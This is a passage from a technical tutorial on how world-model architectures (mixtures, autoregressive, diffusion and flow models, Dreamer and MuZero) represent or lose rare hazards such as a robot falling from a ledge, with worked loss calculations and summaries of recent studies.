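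| Model | Raw angles | Sines and cosines |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic network | 70% | 96% |
| Single Gaussian | 73% | 98% |
| PETS (ensemble of single Gaussians) | 72% | 99% |
| Mixture of ten Gaussians | 96% | 98% |

The percentages are scaled so that 0 is the reward from random actions and 100 is the reward from the same planner using the true dynamics. With angles encoded as sines and cosines, the choice of model hardly matters. With raw angles, the deterministic and single-Gaussian models differ by 3 points, while a model with several peaks gains more than 20. An engineer who compared only the first two might conclude that modelling uncertainty is not worth the effort.

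The ensemble does not help, because each network trains on examples of both outcomes and fits the same broad curve across them. But both outcomes are common near the jump, so the experiment measures how much having too few peaks worsens the predictions. It does not test whether a model with enough peaks would keep one for an outcome that makes up a thousandth of the data.

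## Choosing a model that can represent several outcomes: mixtures, categories, diffusion and flows

A network that outputs a single state or a single bell curve cannot represent a fall that happens once in 1,000 crossings as a separate outcome, however long it trains. Mixtures, categorical outputs, diffusion models and flows can give the fall its own location and probability. They differ in how reliably training finds that location, and in whether an engineer can read the probability from the network or must estimate it by drawing samples.

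### Mixture density networks

A mixture density network outputs several Gaussians for each state and action, with a weight for each. The weights are positive and add up to 1. With $K$ components, the model's density for a next state $y$ is

$$\hat T(y \mid s,a) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k \, \mathcal{N}(y;\, \mu_k, \sigma_k^2),$$

and the loss is the negative logarithm of this density at the recorded outcome. To generate a next state, the program picks component $k$ with probability $w_k$ and draws from its Gaussian. On the ledge, two components are enough. One has weight 0.999 and sits at the height of the path; the other has weight 0.001 and sits 10 metres below. Every imagined crossing is then either safe or a full fall.

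During training, the components share the credit for each recorded outcome. The share of component $k$ is

$$r_k(y) = \frac{w_k \, \mathcal{N}(y;\, \mu_k, \sigma_k^2)}{\sum_j w_j \, \mathcal{N}(y;\, \mu_j, \sigma_j^2)}.$$

Each outcome pulls a component's mean toward it in proportion to the share of the outcome's density that the component contributes, and each component's weight settles at its average share over the data. A component at the bottom of the drop contributes practically all the density for falls and none for safe crossings, so its weight settles at 0.001. The weight returns to this value even if it has drifted down to one in a million, because the other component, 100 standard deviations away, still contributes far less density to a fall.

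Getting a component to the bottom of the drop is harder. Suppose the second component starts 20 metres above the path, while the first covers the path. The first is closer to every outcome, including the falls, so training attributes almost none of the data to the second. The second component's mean hardly moves and its weight shrinks. The first widens to cover both outcomes, and the mixture collapses into the single Gaussian that misses the fall. If crossings make up 1 per cent of the log, this collapse raises the average loss by only 0.012 nats per step.

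A mixture can also fit a fall too tightly. If the log contains only one fall, a component can centre on it and shrink its standard deviation toward zero, which raises the likelihood without limit. The model then predicts that exact fall and no other. A minimum standard deviation prevents this. Starting some components at clusters in the data, including the recorded falls, makes the first kind of collapse less likely. Printing the weights and means for a few known dangerous crossings during training can also help, since the average loss may not reveal either fault.

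### Bins and autoregressive models

Another option is to divide the possible outcomes into bins and have the network output a probability for each. The loss is $-\log q_b$, where $b$ is the bin that contains the recorded outcome. In the ledge example, covering the range from 1 metre above the path to 12 metres below it takes 26 half-metre bins. The bin for a 10-metre fall exists from the start, so the network only has to learn its probability. The bins limit what the model can predict, so a 15-metre fall would have to go into the lowest one.

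Bins become impractical when the state has many variables. Ten variables with 26 bins each have about 140 trillion combinations. An autoregressive model avoids this by predicting the variables one at a time, each given those already drawn:

$$\hat T(s' \mid s,a) = \prod_{j=1}^{d} \hat T_j\left(s'_j \mid s'_1, \dots, s'_{j-1}, s, a\right).$$

Its loss is the sum of the negative log-probabilities of the individual variables, and each variable can be modeled with a set of bins, a Gaussian or a mixture.

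Drawing the variables in sequence, each conditioned on the earlier ones, preserves the dependence between them in rare events. Suppose the state records the robot's height and whether it is damaged, and every fall causes damage. A model that draws the two variables independently gives a fall and damage each a probability of 0.001, so they occur together once in a million crossings, and nearly every imagined fall leaves the robot undamaged. If the 10,000-unit penalty applies only to damaged robots at the bottom, the shortcut's estimated value is +0.99. An autoregressive model avoids this error by drawing the height first and then the damage given that height. A mixture also avoids it if each component covers all the variables.

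Kégl and colleagues (2021) showed on Acrobot that a dynamics model can benefit from predicting a distribution with several peaks. Benechehab, Thomas and Kégl (2024) followed up in *Deep Autoregressive Density Nets vs Neural Ensembles for Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning*, using fixed datasets from Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. They compared an autoregressive model with a network that predicts all variables independently, and with an ensemble of such networks. They then trained policies on imagined rollouts from each, reducing the reward when predictions were uncertain.

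On data from a half-trained policy, the resulting policies scored 67 with the autoregressive model, 33 with the single network and 14 with the ensemble, where 100 is the score of a fully trained agent. On data from random actions, the autoregressive model and the ensemble both scored about 32. The study used only three training runs per result, and on two of the four datasets the autoregressive score was uncertain by about 20 points.

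The autoregressive model was worse at long predictions. On the random-action data, it explained 50 per cent of the variance ten steps ahead, compared with 94 per cent for the ensemble. Benechehab and colleagues suggest that outliers have little effect on the one-step likelihood but compound over a rollout. To save computing time, they gave every model only one Gaussian component, and Hopper is deterministic. So although the results support modelling the dependence between variables, they don't show whether a mixture would keep a rare fall among its predictions.

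### Diffusion models

A diffusion model learns to remove noise. Training takes a recorded next state $y$, adds Gaussian noise of a random size $\sigma$, and asks a network $f_\theta$ to recover the original. One form of the loss is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\big\| f_\theta(y + \sigma\varepsilon,\, \sigma,\, s,\, a) - y \big\|^2,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is standard Gaussian noise. To generate a next state, the program starts from pure noise and removes it in many small steps, following the network's prediction at each one.

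This is also squared error, so the best prediction is still an average, but the average now depends on the noisy state and the noise level. Suppose the noisy height is 10 metres below the path. When the noise is 10 metres, this is weak evidence of a fall, so the best prediction is 2 centimetres below the path. At 3 metres of noise it is 2.1 metres below, and at 2 metres it is 9.96 metres below. A sample that is still near the bottom when the noise has shrunk this far therefore ends in a full fall. If the network is exact, 1 in 1,000 samples will fall.

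A small error in the network can still change that frequency greatly. In *Generalizing Score-based generative models for Heavy-tailed Distributions*, Fassina, Cardoso and colleagues (2026) prove a bound on the divergence between the model's samples and slightly noisy data. The bound adds together the mismatch in the starting noise, the network's denoising error and the error from taking finite steps. In the ledge example, a total below 0.006 nats would still allow a model that gives the fall a probability of one in a million.

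### Flow matching

Flow matching also turns noise into data, but it learns a velocity. Training draws a noise sample $x_0$ and a recorded outcome $x_1$, and picks a point on the straight line between them:

$$x_\tau = (1-\tau)\,x_0 + \tau x_1, \qquad 0 \le \tau \le 1.$$

The network $u_\theta$ learns to predict the direction of travel from that point, with the loss

$$\mathbb{E}\,\big\| u_\theta(x_\tau, \tau, s, a) - (x_1 - x_0) \big\|^2.$$

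The program generates an outcome by drawing fresh noise and following the learned velocity from $\tau = 0$ to $\tau = 1$. The starting noise alone determines the sample's endpoint.

For a single variable such as height, the paths from noise to outcome cannot cross, so the lowest noise draws become the lowest outcomes. On the ledge, the 0.1 per cent of draws below −3.09 standard deviations end in a fall, while those just above that value end on the path. A smooth network cannot jump from one outcome to the other. If the map from noise to height has a Lipschitz constant of 100, moving from the path to the bottom takes a strip of noise at least 0.1 wide. With the strip centred on −3.09, about 1 sample in 3,000 lands partway down, at heights where no real crossing ends.

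Porcher and colleagues use flow matching in FlowWM, the stochastic model from the bouncing-shapes experiment. It takes 16 frames as input and predicts the features that a frozen image network extracts from each of the next 16. The distances given earlier, from each prediction to the nearest valid future, are precision errors. The researchers also measured recall error, the average distance from each valid future to the nearest prediction, which is high if the model leaves some futures out.

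| Model | Precision error | Recall error |
|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM (deterministic, one frame at a time) | 16.1 | 19.9 |
| Deterministic model with FlowWM's architecture | 15.7 | 18.8 |
| Earlier stochastic model on the same features | 14.5 | 14.3 |
| FlowWM | 4.35 | 4.28 |
| Features of the true future | 1.01 | 0.98 |

The earlier stochastic model did little better than the deterministic ones, so being able to generate several futures is not enough. Porcher and colleagues attribute the gap to design choices that matter when the features have hundreds of dimensions, such as a wide output layer and more training at high noise levels.

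At each bounce the two branches are equally likely, so the experiment shows that FlowWM can cover several futures but not that it would give a rare one the right probability. Neither error measures how often the model predicts each outcome, so on the ledge, a model that predicted a fall on half of all crossings would have perfect precision and recall. FlowWM also takes no actions as input, and Porcher and colleagues leave planning with it to future work.

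The computation needed for sampling also matters. FlowWM takes 50 steps to generate each prediction, so drawing the 3,000 or so samples needed to be fairly sure of seeing a fall would take about 150,000 runs of the network for a single crossing. For states with few variables, a mixture or a binned model has the practical advantage that the engineer can read the probability of a fall directly from its output.

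### Heavy tails are a different problem

The fall is a rare mode, meaning a separate outcome in a known place with a small probability. A heavy tail, by contrast, is a range of ever larger outcomes whose probability shrinks slowly. Repair costs might have a heavy tail, for example if the chance of a cost above $t$ units is $t^{-2}$ for $t \ge 1$. Costs above 10 would then occur once in 100 accidents, and costs above 1,000 once in a million. Formally, the distribution of $X$ has a heavy right tail if the average of $e^{\lambda X}$ is infinite for every $\lambda > 0$.

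Diffusion and flow models usually start from Gaussian noise, which has light tails. A theorem that Jaini and colleagues proved in 2020 states that a Lipschitz map of light-tailed noise has light-tailed outputs. The reason is short. If $F$ has Lipschitz constant $L$, an output can be no further from $F(0)$ than $L$ times the size of the noise, so

$$P\big(|F(Z)| > r\big) \le P\left(|Z| > \frac{r - |F(0)|}{L}\right).$$

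With $L = 100$ and $F(0) = 0$, an output above 1,000 needs a noise draw more than 10 standard deviations from zero, which has a chance of about $10^{-23}$ instead of one in a million. Networks built from linear layers and standard activation functions are Lipschitz, so the theorem covers most of them.

The theorem applies to extremes beyond a finite range, which matter when a reward or cost has no natural ceiling. It doesn't limit accuracy within that range, since a network can have a large $L$. Under the theorem, a model can still represent the fall, because a robot that lands either on the path or 10 metres below it has a bounded range of outcomes, and a bounded distribution is light-tailed.

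*Tail Annealing for Heavy-Tailed Flow Matching* (Pachebat, 2026) works around the theorem by transforming the data before training. Each heavy-tailed variable $x$ becomes $\operatorname{sign}(x)\log(1+|x|)$, which turns a power-law tail into an exponential one. An ordinary flow learns the transformed data, and the inverse transformation restores the original scale after sampling. In tests with ten variables, the median error in the average of the most extreme 1 per cent of outcomes was 0.23, compared with 0.42 to 0.88 for three methods designed for heavy tails.

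Pachebat's abstract reports no severe divergences in 2,880 runs. But with the heaviest tails and ten variables, 14 per cent of runs exceeded the error that Pachebat elsewhere labels a catastrophic failure. The inverse transformation is exponential, so it magnifies small errors far out in the tail.

The other main approach changes the noise. In *Heavy-Tailed Flow Matching via Random Clocks*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) first draw a random scale, then Gaussian noise of that size. Occasional large scales give the noise a heavy tail overall, but for any fixed scale the training target is the same as in ordinary flow matching. On nine clusters of unequal size, the method raised a combined precision and recall score from 0.888 to 0.962. It also improved generated images on a version of CIFAR-10 with few examples of some classes, and matched the extremes of weather data more closely.

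Cherkaoui, Halconruy and Ocello (2026), in *Do Heavy Tails Help Diffusion?*, reach a less favourable conclusion. They derive error bounds for a Gaussian diffusion model and for DLPM, which uses heavy-tailed noise. With more noising steps, DLPM's starting error shrinks exponentially, but its bound on training error grows in proportion to the number of steps. The bounds use different assumptions and do not show which model has the smaller total error, so the experiments matter more for comparing the two.

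The Gaussian model recovered 56.3 per cent of the expected share of rare classes on a version of the CIFAR-100 image dataset in which the largest class had ten times as many examples as the smallest. Two heavy-tailed models, DLPM and t-EDM, recovered 11.3 and 5.6 per cent respectively. On synthetic data, t-EDM produced almost the same tail with its network switched off. Its extreme values came mainly from the noise and the sampling procedure, so a good match in the tail did not show that it had learned anything about the events there.

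The two studies are hard to reconcile because they use different models, datasets and metrics. Yang and colleagues report overall image quality, which depends mostly on the common classes. Cherkaoui and colleagues count the rare classes directly, but base their results on one final training run per model. The direct count is more relevant to a rare mode such as the fall, and it gives no reason to prefer heavy-tailed noise.

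In a two-dimensional test, Fassina and colleagues found that a conventionally trained denoising network reproduced a heavy tail when sampling started from a suitably heavy-tailed distribution, but not when it started from the usual Gaussian. Heavy-tailed data stay heavy-tailed after any finite amount of Gaussian noise is added, so a Gaussian start leaves out the most extreme samples before denoising begins.

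The Gaussian models in *Radial Tail Repair* (Cherkaoui, Halconruy and Ocello, 2026) were reasonably accurate on synthetic data for events as rare as about 1 in 10,000, but increasingly under-represented rarer ones. With 25,000 training examples, each variable had only two or three values that extreme, so the models were accurate up to about the rarest values in the training data.

Radial Tail Repair corrects the samples without changing the trained model. It fits one power law to the largest real outcomes and another to the largest generated ones, then stretches the generated extremes until their frequencies match those of the real ones. This improved the tail on synthetic and weather data but overcorrected on wildfire sizes, where the fitted power law described the data poorly. The method cannot restore a missing mode, such as a fall that the model never generates, because it only stretches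 outcomes already in the samples.

None of these heavy-tail experiments used a model that takes actions, so their value for planning remains untested.

### Storing an event and sampling it

A model can learn the right probability for the fall and still not produce falls in its rollouts, because the sampling settings change the probabilities. Greedy sampling always takes the most likely outcome, which reduces the effective $q$ to zero. Temperature is a milder adjustment. It raises each probability to the power $1/\tau$, where $\tau$ is now the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to 1. Temperatures below 1 favour likely outcomes. For a binned model that has stored exactly $q = 0.001$:

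| Temperature | Sampled probability of a fall | Predicted value of the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 0 | +1 |
| 0.5 | 1/1,000,000 | +0.99 |
| 0.7 | 1/19,000 | +0.48 |
| 0.8 | 1/5,600 | −0.8 |
| 1 | 1/1,000 | −9 |

The robot's choice changes at a temperature of about 0.75. Settings that discard the least likely outcomes, such as keeping only the top 99 per cent of the probability, remove the fall altogether. The equivalent setting in flow models is the scale of the starting noise. If the noise is 20 per cent smaller than in training, only 1 draw in 18,000 is below −3.09, and the robot takes the shortcut.

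Guidance can have a similar effect in diffusion and flow models. It exaggerates the difference between the network's prediction with a condition, such as an action or a text prompt, and its prediction without one. Outcomes that the condition makes less likely become rarer still. Suppose falls occur in 1 per cent of all recorded clips but in 0.1 per cent of those labelled "robot crosses ledge". In the ideal case, guidance at strength 3, where 1 means no exaggeration, samples from a density proportional to $p(y \mid c)^3 / p(y)^2$, where $c$ is the label. This lowers the probability of a fall from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 100,000. Guidance settings that make individual videos look better may therefore be unsuitable for estimating risk. Guidance can also steer samples toward failures, which is useful in stress testing.

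In *Neural noise enables accurate internal simulation of rare events*, Zhang, Herman and Chao (2026) studied the difference between storing and sampling, using an attractor network as a model of the brain. Each event corresponds to a stable pattern of activity in the network. They trained the network on a random 6,000-step sequence of common and rare events, then fixed its connections and let it replay sequences without further input.

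Without noise, the replay settled into a repeating cycle with the wrong frequency of rare events. One network skipped many common events, so rare ones made up too much of its replay. Another never entered the rare sequence, even though its strongest learned connection led there, because the rare event's low overall frequency outweighed that connection. Moderate noise brought both networks closer to the true frequencies, but too much noise destroyed the learned order.

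The connections stayed the same, so the improvement came entirely from how the network sampled what it had already learned. But the rare events made up 6.7 to 20 per cent of the total, so the study gives little indication of how much noise would be right for an event that happens once in 1,000 steps. Zhang and colleagues also have not shown that adding noise would correct an engineered world model.

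An engineer can check a mixture or binned model for this fault by comparing its stored probability of a fall with the frequency of falls under the planner's own sampling settings. If the model stores $q = 0.001$ but 100,000 sampled crossings contain two falls instead of about 100, the sampler is at fault and more training data will not help. Flow models store no such probability, but following the flow backward from a recorded fall gives the density the model assigns to it under standard noise. If that density is reasonable but the planner's rollouts still contain too few falls, the noise scale and guidance are the first settings to check.

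## Keeping small and infrequent hazards in a Dreamer-style latent state

A mixture or a flow can represent the fall as a separate outcome, but only in terms of the model's state. If that state omits the crack in the ledge, no output distribution can recover it. Dreamer uses a recurrent state-space model to learn its latent state from camera images. Such a model can lose a small, infrequent hazard when the encoder compresses an image or when the model predicts the next state without an image.

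### The recurrent state-space model

The latent state has two components. The recurrent state $h_t$ is a vector that carries memory from one step to the next. The stochastic state $z_t$ describes what the latest image adds to that memory. It consists of several categorical variables, each set to one of 16 to 96 codes, depending on the size of the model. In DreamerV3, the 2023 version, Hafner and colleagues train six networks around this state:

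| Network | Output | Input | Needed in imagined rollouts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence model | $h_t$ | previous $h$, $z$ and action | yes |
| Encoder | $z_t$ | $h_t$ and the image | only for the starting state |
| Transition prior | a prediction of $z_t$ | $h_t$ | yes |
| Decoder | the image | $h_t$, $z_t$ | no |
| Reward head | the reward | $h_t$, $z_t$ | yes |
| Continuation head | whether the episode goes on | $h_t$, $z_t$ | yes |

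During training, the encoder sets $z_t$ from a real image at every step. A rollout has no images after its starting point, so the prior samples $z_t$ using only the recurrent state $h_t$. The decoder affects the policy only by influencing what information the encoder learns to store in $z_t$.

Write $E_t$ for the encoder's distribution over $z_t$ and $P_t$ for the prior's. The loss for one step is

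$$L_{\text{image}} + L_{\text{reward}} + L_{\text{cont}} + \max\big(1, \mathrm{KL}[\operatorname{sg}(E_t)\,\|\,P_t]\big) + 0.1\max\big(1, \mathrm{KL}[E_t\,\|\,\operatorname{sg}(P_t)]\big).$$

The first three terms are negative log-likelihoods for the image, the reward and the continuation flag; the image term amounts to squared error. The other two terms use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures in nats how poorly $P_t$ predicts a state drawn from $E_t$. The symbol sg means "stop gradient", so training treats the bracketed quantity as fixed. The dynamics term, with weight 1, therefore trains the prior to predict the encoder's output. The representation term, with weight 0.1, trains the encoder to produce states that the prior can predict.

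Both KL terms have a floor of 1 nat, below which they are constant and give no training signal. Hafner and colleagues added the floor because a model could otherwise make its states easy to predict by leaving most of the image out of them.

### Four millionths of the pixels

Suppose a hazard covers 4 × 4 pixels of a 64 × 64 image and appears in one frame in 1,000. It fills 16 of the 4,096 pixels in that frame, so its share of all the pixels that the loss scores is

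$$\frac{16}{4096} \times \frac{1}{1000} \approx 3.9 \times 10^{-6}.$$

The hazard's share of the pixels somewhat understates its share of the loss, because the loss sums errors and a static background soon contributes almost none. If the hazard differs from its surroundings by 0.2 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, and moving leaves and shadows leave an average squared error of 0.001 across the image, then omitting the hazard accounts for only about 0.016 per cent of the remaining error, although that is 40 times its share of the pixels.

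Even a fully trained encoder may reach a lower loss by omitting the hazard. In a toy calculation, suppose a single code represents the hazard and the prior assigns that code its true frequency, 0.001. Registering the hazard then produces a KL of $-\ln 0.001 = 6.9$ nats on that frame, which is 5.9 above the floor, and the representation term adds a tenth of this excess, about 0.6, to the encoder's loss. If the image loss is half the squared error, summed over pixels and three colour channels, registering the hazard reduces it by 0.96 at a contrast of 0.2 but only 0.24 at a contrast of 0.1. The total loss is therefore lowest when the encoder registers the more visible hazard and omits the fainter one. The hazard's frequency affects this comparison only through its logarithm. Rarity does more damage by slowing learning, since only one frame in 1,000 provides a gradient towards registering the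 hazard.

### What the one-nat floor does to the prior

The hazard appears in rollouts only if the prior generates it, even when the encoder can detect it in real images. Another toy calculation, using DreamerV3's published equations, illustrates how the floor affects the prior. In it, one latent variable has an ordinary code and a hazard code, and the encoder is always certain which applies. The hazard appears unpredictably with probability $p = 0.001$, and the prior gives it probability $q$.

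On an ordinary step the KL is $-\ln(1-q)$, which stays below the 1-nat floor until $q$ reaches $1 - 1/e \approx 0.63$. Ordinary steps give no signal to lower $q$ before then. On a step with the hazard the KL is $-\ln q$, which is 6.9 nats at $q = 0.001$ and falls to the floor only at $q = 1/e \approx 0.37$, so these steps push $q$ up until it reaches 0.37. The loss is at its minimum for any $q$ between 0.37 and 0.63, which means the prior would sample the hazard hundreds of times too often.

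The floor applies to the whole of $z_t$, however, so the result depends on how unpredictable the rest of the scene is:

| KL from the rest of the scene (nats per step) | Ordinary steps lower $q$ only above | Best $q$ for the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.63 | 0.37 to 0.63 |
| 0.5 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| 0.9 | 0.095 | 0.095 |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 1 or more | 0 | 0.001 |

A perfectly trained prior therefore either gets the frequency right or exaggerates it. In practice the prior can still miss the hazard, because the signal that raises $q$ is as weak as for any other rare outcome, and training may end before $q$ rises enough. The KL for a faint hazard can also stay below the floor, in which case the prior gets no signal to raise $q$ if the scene is otherwise predictable. For example, if the encoder gives the hazard code a probability of only 20 per cent when the hazard is in view, the KL at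 $q = 0.001$ is 0.88 nats, which is below the floor.

DreamerV3 has one accidental safeguard because it mixes 1 per cent of a uniform distribution into every categorical variable. With 96 codes per variable, the hazard code keeps a probability of at least 1 in 9,600, just above the 1 in 10,000 at which the robot on the ledge changes its choice. But every meaningless code gets the same minimum. The prior also draws the variables independently given $h_t$, so a hazard that needs particular codes in two variables has a minimum probability of about 1 in 92 million.

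In *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026) looked for rollout failures by freezing the world models of five trained agents and letting a separately trained policy play inside each one. In DreamerV3's rollouts, the ball disappeared. A new policy trained entirely inside that frozen model scored −20.9 in the real game, where the worst possible score is −21, compared with −5.5 for the original agent. Rollouts from the original agents' own policies had looked consistent, so anyone who watched only those would have missed the fault. Pong's ball is small but not rare, which suggests that small size alone can cause this kind of failure.

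An engineer can find where a hazard is lost by encoding real frames that contain it and decoding the resulting latent states. If the hazard appears in the decoded frames but in far too few rollouts, the cause is the prior, the memory, or the tendency of latent rollouts to drift toward familiar states. If it doesn't appear in the decoded frames, a small classifier trained on the latent states can show whether the encoder dropped it or the decoder failed to reconstruct it.

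### How Dreamer 4 differs

Dreamer 4 first trains a tokenizer, a network that compresses video frames into continuous vectors, and then freezes it. The tokenizer's loss combines squared error with LPIPS, a measure of perceptual similarity, and training hides up to 90 per cent of the image patches from the encoder. A transformer then learns to predict the next frame's vectors with a variant of flow matching that needs four steps per frame. This transformer replaces the recurrent state and KL-trained prior of earlier Dreamer versions.

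The reward head is trained after the tokenizer is frozen, so reward training cannot restore a hazard that the tokenizer has left out. In DreamerV3, by contrast, the gradient from the reward head reaches the encoder. The transformer also has a context of only 9.6 seconds, so it can lose a hazard last seen before that window.

Hafner and colleagues make one choice about training data that helps with rare failures. When they add the policy and reward heads, half of the training sequences show a player accomplishing a task. They apply the dynamics loss only to the other half, which is sampled uniformly, "to avoid optimistic generations".

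Flow-based models can lose objects too. *Frozen Flows Forget* (2026) shows a 64-step rollout from a model retrained on latent states alone. An object held by a robot is missing from steps 28 to 40 and reappears only in the basket. With the paper's repair, the object stayed in view throughout.

### Object vanishing and training without a decoder

*Dreaming* (Okada and Taniguchi, 2020) named the encoder's failure "object vanishing". In the original Dreamer, small or thin objects were missing from reconstructions or appeared in the wrong place, which the paper attributed to the weak error signal from so few pixels. *Dreaming* removed the decoder and used contrastive learning, which trains the model to match each latent state to its own image among the others in a batch.

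| Task | Dreamer | Dreaming |
|---|---|---|
| Catch a ball in a cup | 698 | 925 |
| Reach a small target | 8 | 868 |
| Turn an object to a small target | 264 | 752 |
| Reach with an industrial arm | 652 | 845 |
| Insert a millimetre-sized connector | 169 | 629 |
| Walk (two legs) | 955 | 469 |
| Run ("cheetah") | 781 | 566 |
| Hop (one leg) | 172 | 78 |

Results varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of up to 391 for Dreaming, but the model's failure to keep the floor pattern clearly explains the drop on the last three tasks. The camera follows the robot, so the moving floor is the main clue to its speed. The robot's posture is enough to tell images apart, so the contrastive loss did little to make the model encode the floor. Likewise, if every frame with a hazard such as a loose stone also differs from the rest in the robot's pose, the model can match states to images without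 recording the stone.

Removing the decoder was not enough by itself. A simpler contrastive version of Dreamer scored 115 on the small-target task, and Dreaming without randomly cropped training images scored 11. Morihira, Nahar and colleagues (2026), in *R2-Dreamer*, object that random shifts can cut small objects out of the picture. Their method needs no altered images. It compares a projection of the latent state with the encoder's features over a batch, using the matrix of correlations $C$ between them:

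$$\sum_i (1 - C_{ii})^2 + \alpha \sum_{i \ne j} C_{ij}^2.$$

The first sum makes the latent state predict each feature, and the second makes the features carry different information. Because the method standardises every feature first, a feature that depends on 16 pixels counts as much as one that depends on the whole background. Morihira and colleagues report substantial gains over their baselines on control tasks with shrunken objects, including a reaching target a third of its usual size, and roughly equal performance on standard tasks.

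This addresses size more directly than rarity. DreamerV3 uses batches of 1,024 steps, so a hazard that occurs on average once in 1,000 steps is absent from 36 per cent of batches even if its appearances are independent. The target also comes from the encoder, so it can't include a hazard that the encoder does not represent.

*Dreamer-CDP* (Hauri and Zenke, 2026) reports that earlier versions of Dreamer without a decoder did worse than Dreamer on Crafter, a more varied survival game. Its own decoder-free version, which predicts continuous, deterministic representations, matches Dreamer there. Together these results show that a decoder is not essential for good scores, but none of them measures whether a rare object stays in the latent state.

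### Masks and filters

Another option is to keep the decoder and change which pixels it has to reproduce. Lu and colleagues add a second image loss for a named object. A segmentation model marks the object's pixels with $m_i = 1$ and the rest with 0, and the extra loss is

$$\frac{\sum_i m_i (x_i - \hat x_i)^2}{\max(1, \sum_i m_i)}.$$

Dividing by the size of the region gives a 16-pixel object the same weight as a large one. With the ball as the named object, the scores of policies trained on images from DreamerV3's frozen model improved from −19.2 to −13.4. Three other agents gained between 8.6 and 12.0 points, while a fifth stayed at −21 because its model responded poorly to actions. Lu and colleagues chose the weight of the extra loss using the same score they report, which somewhat inflates the gains. For a rare hazard, the formula removes the factor of 256 due to size but not the factor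 of 1,000 due to frequency, because the mask is empty in 999 of every 1,000 frames.

The Simulus agent illustrates the difference between compression and prediction. Its tokenizer and dynamics model are separate, and the extra loss trained only the tokenizer. The agent's policy score improved, but its rollouts did not clearly improve.

In *Make the Pertinent Salient*, Kim, Lanier and colleagues (2024) go further and black out everything except the objects a person has marked as relevant, so the decoder reproduces only those objects. With exact masks from a simulator, agents facing distracting backgrounds did as well as agents trained without distractions. With masks from a segmentation model fine-tuned on one to ten examples, they often did nearly as well. The segmentation model sometimes misses part of an object, so the method skips the colour loss on pixels where a mask predicted by the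 world model suggests that the first mask has left out something relevant.

The model in *TaskSense* (Islam and Huber, 2026) learns its own mask. It assigns an attention value to each cell of an 8 × 8 grid, dims the cells with low values before encoding the image, and reconstructs only the dimmed version. A penalty on total attention keeps the undimmed area small. Another loss trains the encoder's features to predict the agent's last action, so that the mask doesn't hide everything.

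Across six tasks with distracting backgrounds, TaskSense averaged 490.2, compared with 397.0 for DreamerV3. With ordinary backgrounds it averaged 708.4 against 777.3, and on one running task it scored 474.0 against 723.9. Islam and Huber describe the ordinary results as a match, but the average is 9 per cent lower, so the filter probably removes something useful. The filter also handles sudden changes poorly, because the model computes the mask from the previous latent state, before it processes the new image. If a stone comes loose in a dimmed part of the picture, it can't affect the mask for that image.

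### Hazards that have never cost anything

Task-focused training helps preserve a fall that is in the log with its penalty, though critics can object that it keeps only what the reward has already marked as important. If DreamerV3's latent state does not record the fall, the reward head can at best assign the penalty a probability equal to its frequency, 0.001, which gives a loss of 6.9 nats each time a fall occurs. If falls also end the episode, the continuation head adds another 6.9. In the earlier toy calculation, registering a hazard added 0.6 to the encoder's loss and reduced the image loss by at most 0.96, so the two heads provide a far stronger training signal to record the fall than the image loss does.

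A larger penalty does not strengthen the training signal for keeping a hazard in the latent state. DreamerV3's reward head sorts rewards into exponentially spaced bins, and its loss depends only on the probabilities it assigns to those bins. Failing to predict a 10,000-unit fall therefore adds no more to the loss than failing to predict an equally rare 5-unit stumble. If the log records a fall only as the end of an episode, the agent learns that falling forfeits later rewards, but not that it does 10,000 units of damage.

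Warning signs are harder to preserve than accidents because they bring no immediate penalty. The loss from a fall can still train the encoder to record a crack the camera saw earlier, because gradients run back through the recurrent state, but only if both occur in the same 64-step training sequence. *MuDreamer* (Burchi and Timofte, 2024) replaces image reconstruction with predictions of value and past actions, alongside the usual reward and continuation heads. A value head can mark the crack sooner because it predicts future rewards as well as the current one. However, it needs recorded losses to learn from, as do planners that learn only rewards and values.

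Suppose that loose stones appear in the log but none has yet given way under the robot. The reward, continuation and value losses then do not favour keeping the stones in the latent state. TaskSense does not filter by reward, but a stationary stone provides little information about the robot's last action, and Islam and Huber acknowledge that what predicts actions may differ from what matters in the long run. Masks drawn by people are less prone to this problem, because people can mark loose stones before any accident. But an engineer who leaves stones off the list of objects to mark removes the only loss that would have favoured recording them. Ordinary reconstruction scores every pixel regardless of the task, which is wasteful but gives an unmarked hazard some chance of staying in the latent state.

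*Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (Keller, Kutscher and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence. Its agents explored without a task, and separate heads were later trained on task rewards without changing the world model, so a useful latent state had to contain information that the agent had not yet been rewarded for using. Reconstruction generally led to better control than two versions without it, one of them R2-Dreamer, with exceptions such as transfer between walking tasks from joint readings, where R2-Dreamer did well. On images from Craftax, a version of Crafter, the best combination reached 51 per cent of the score of an agent trained on the task. These experiments support keeping a reconstruction loss when nobody can list the hazards in advance, but they did not test whether it preserves anything as small and rare as a loose stone.

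## Planning with MuZero-style models that predict only reward and value

MuZero predicts only rewards, values and a policy, so unlike a model trained to reconstruct images, it doesn't have to depict a rare event such as a fall. It can still learn how much a fall reduces the return on average, which is enough for some decisions.

### Three functions and a tree search

MuZero trains three functions together. The representation function $h$ turns the observations so far into a latent state $z^0$. The dynamics function $g$ takes a latent state and an action and returns a reward and the next latent state. The prediction function $f$ returns a policy $p$ and a value $v$ for a latent state:

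$$z^0 = h(o_1,\dots,o_t), \qquad (r^k, z^k) = g(z^{k-1}, a^k), \qquad (p^k, v^k) = f(z^k).$$

Training takes a recorded segment, applies its actions inside the model for a few steps and compares the outputs with three targets. The reward target is the recorded reward. The policy target is the share of visits each action received in the tree search. The value target is the discounted sum of the next $n$ recorded rewards and the search's value for the state reached after them. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that the transition has no explicit target.

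To choose a move, MuZero runs many simulations from the current state. Each one descends a tree of imagined actions, and at every node it takes the action with the highest

$$Q(z,a) + c\, p(a \mid z)\, \frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(z,b)}}{1 + N(z,a)}.$$

$Q$ is the average return found so far, $N$ counts visits and $c$ grows slowly with the number of visits. The second term favours actions that the learned policy rates highly and the search has seldom tried. When a simulation reaches the edge of the tree, it adds a node and averages that node's predicted value into every $Q$ on the path. After the search, the agent favours the most visited action.

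### Value equivalence

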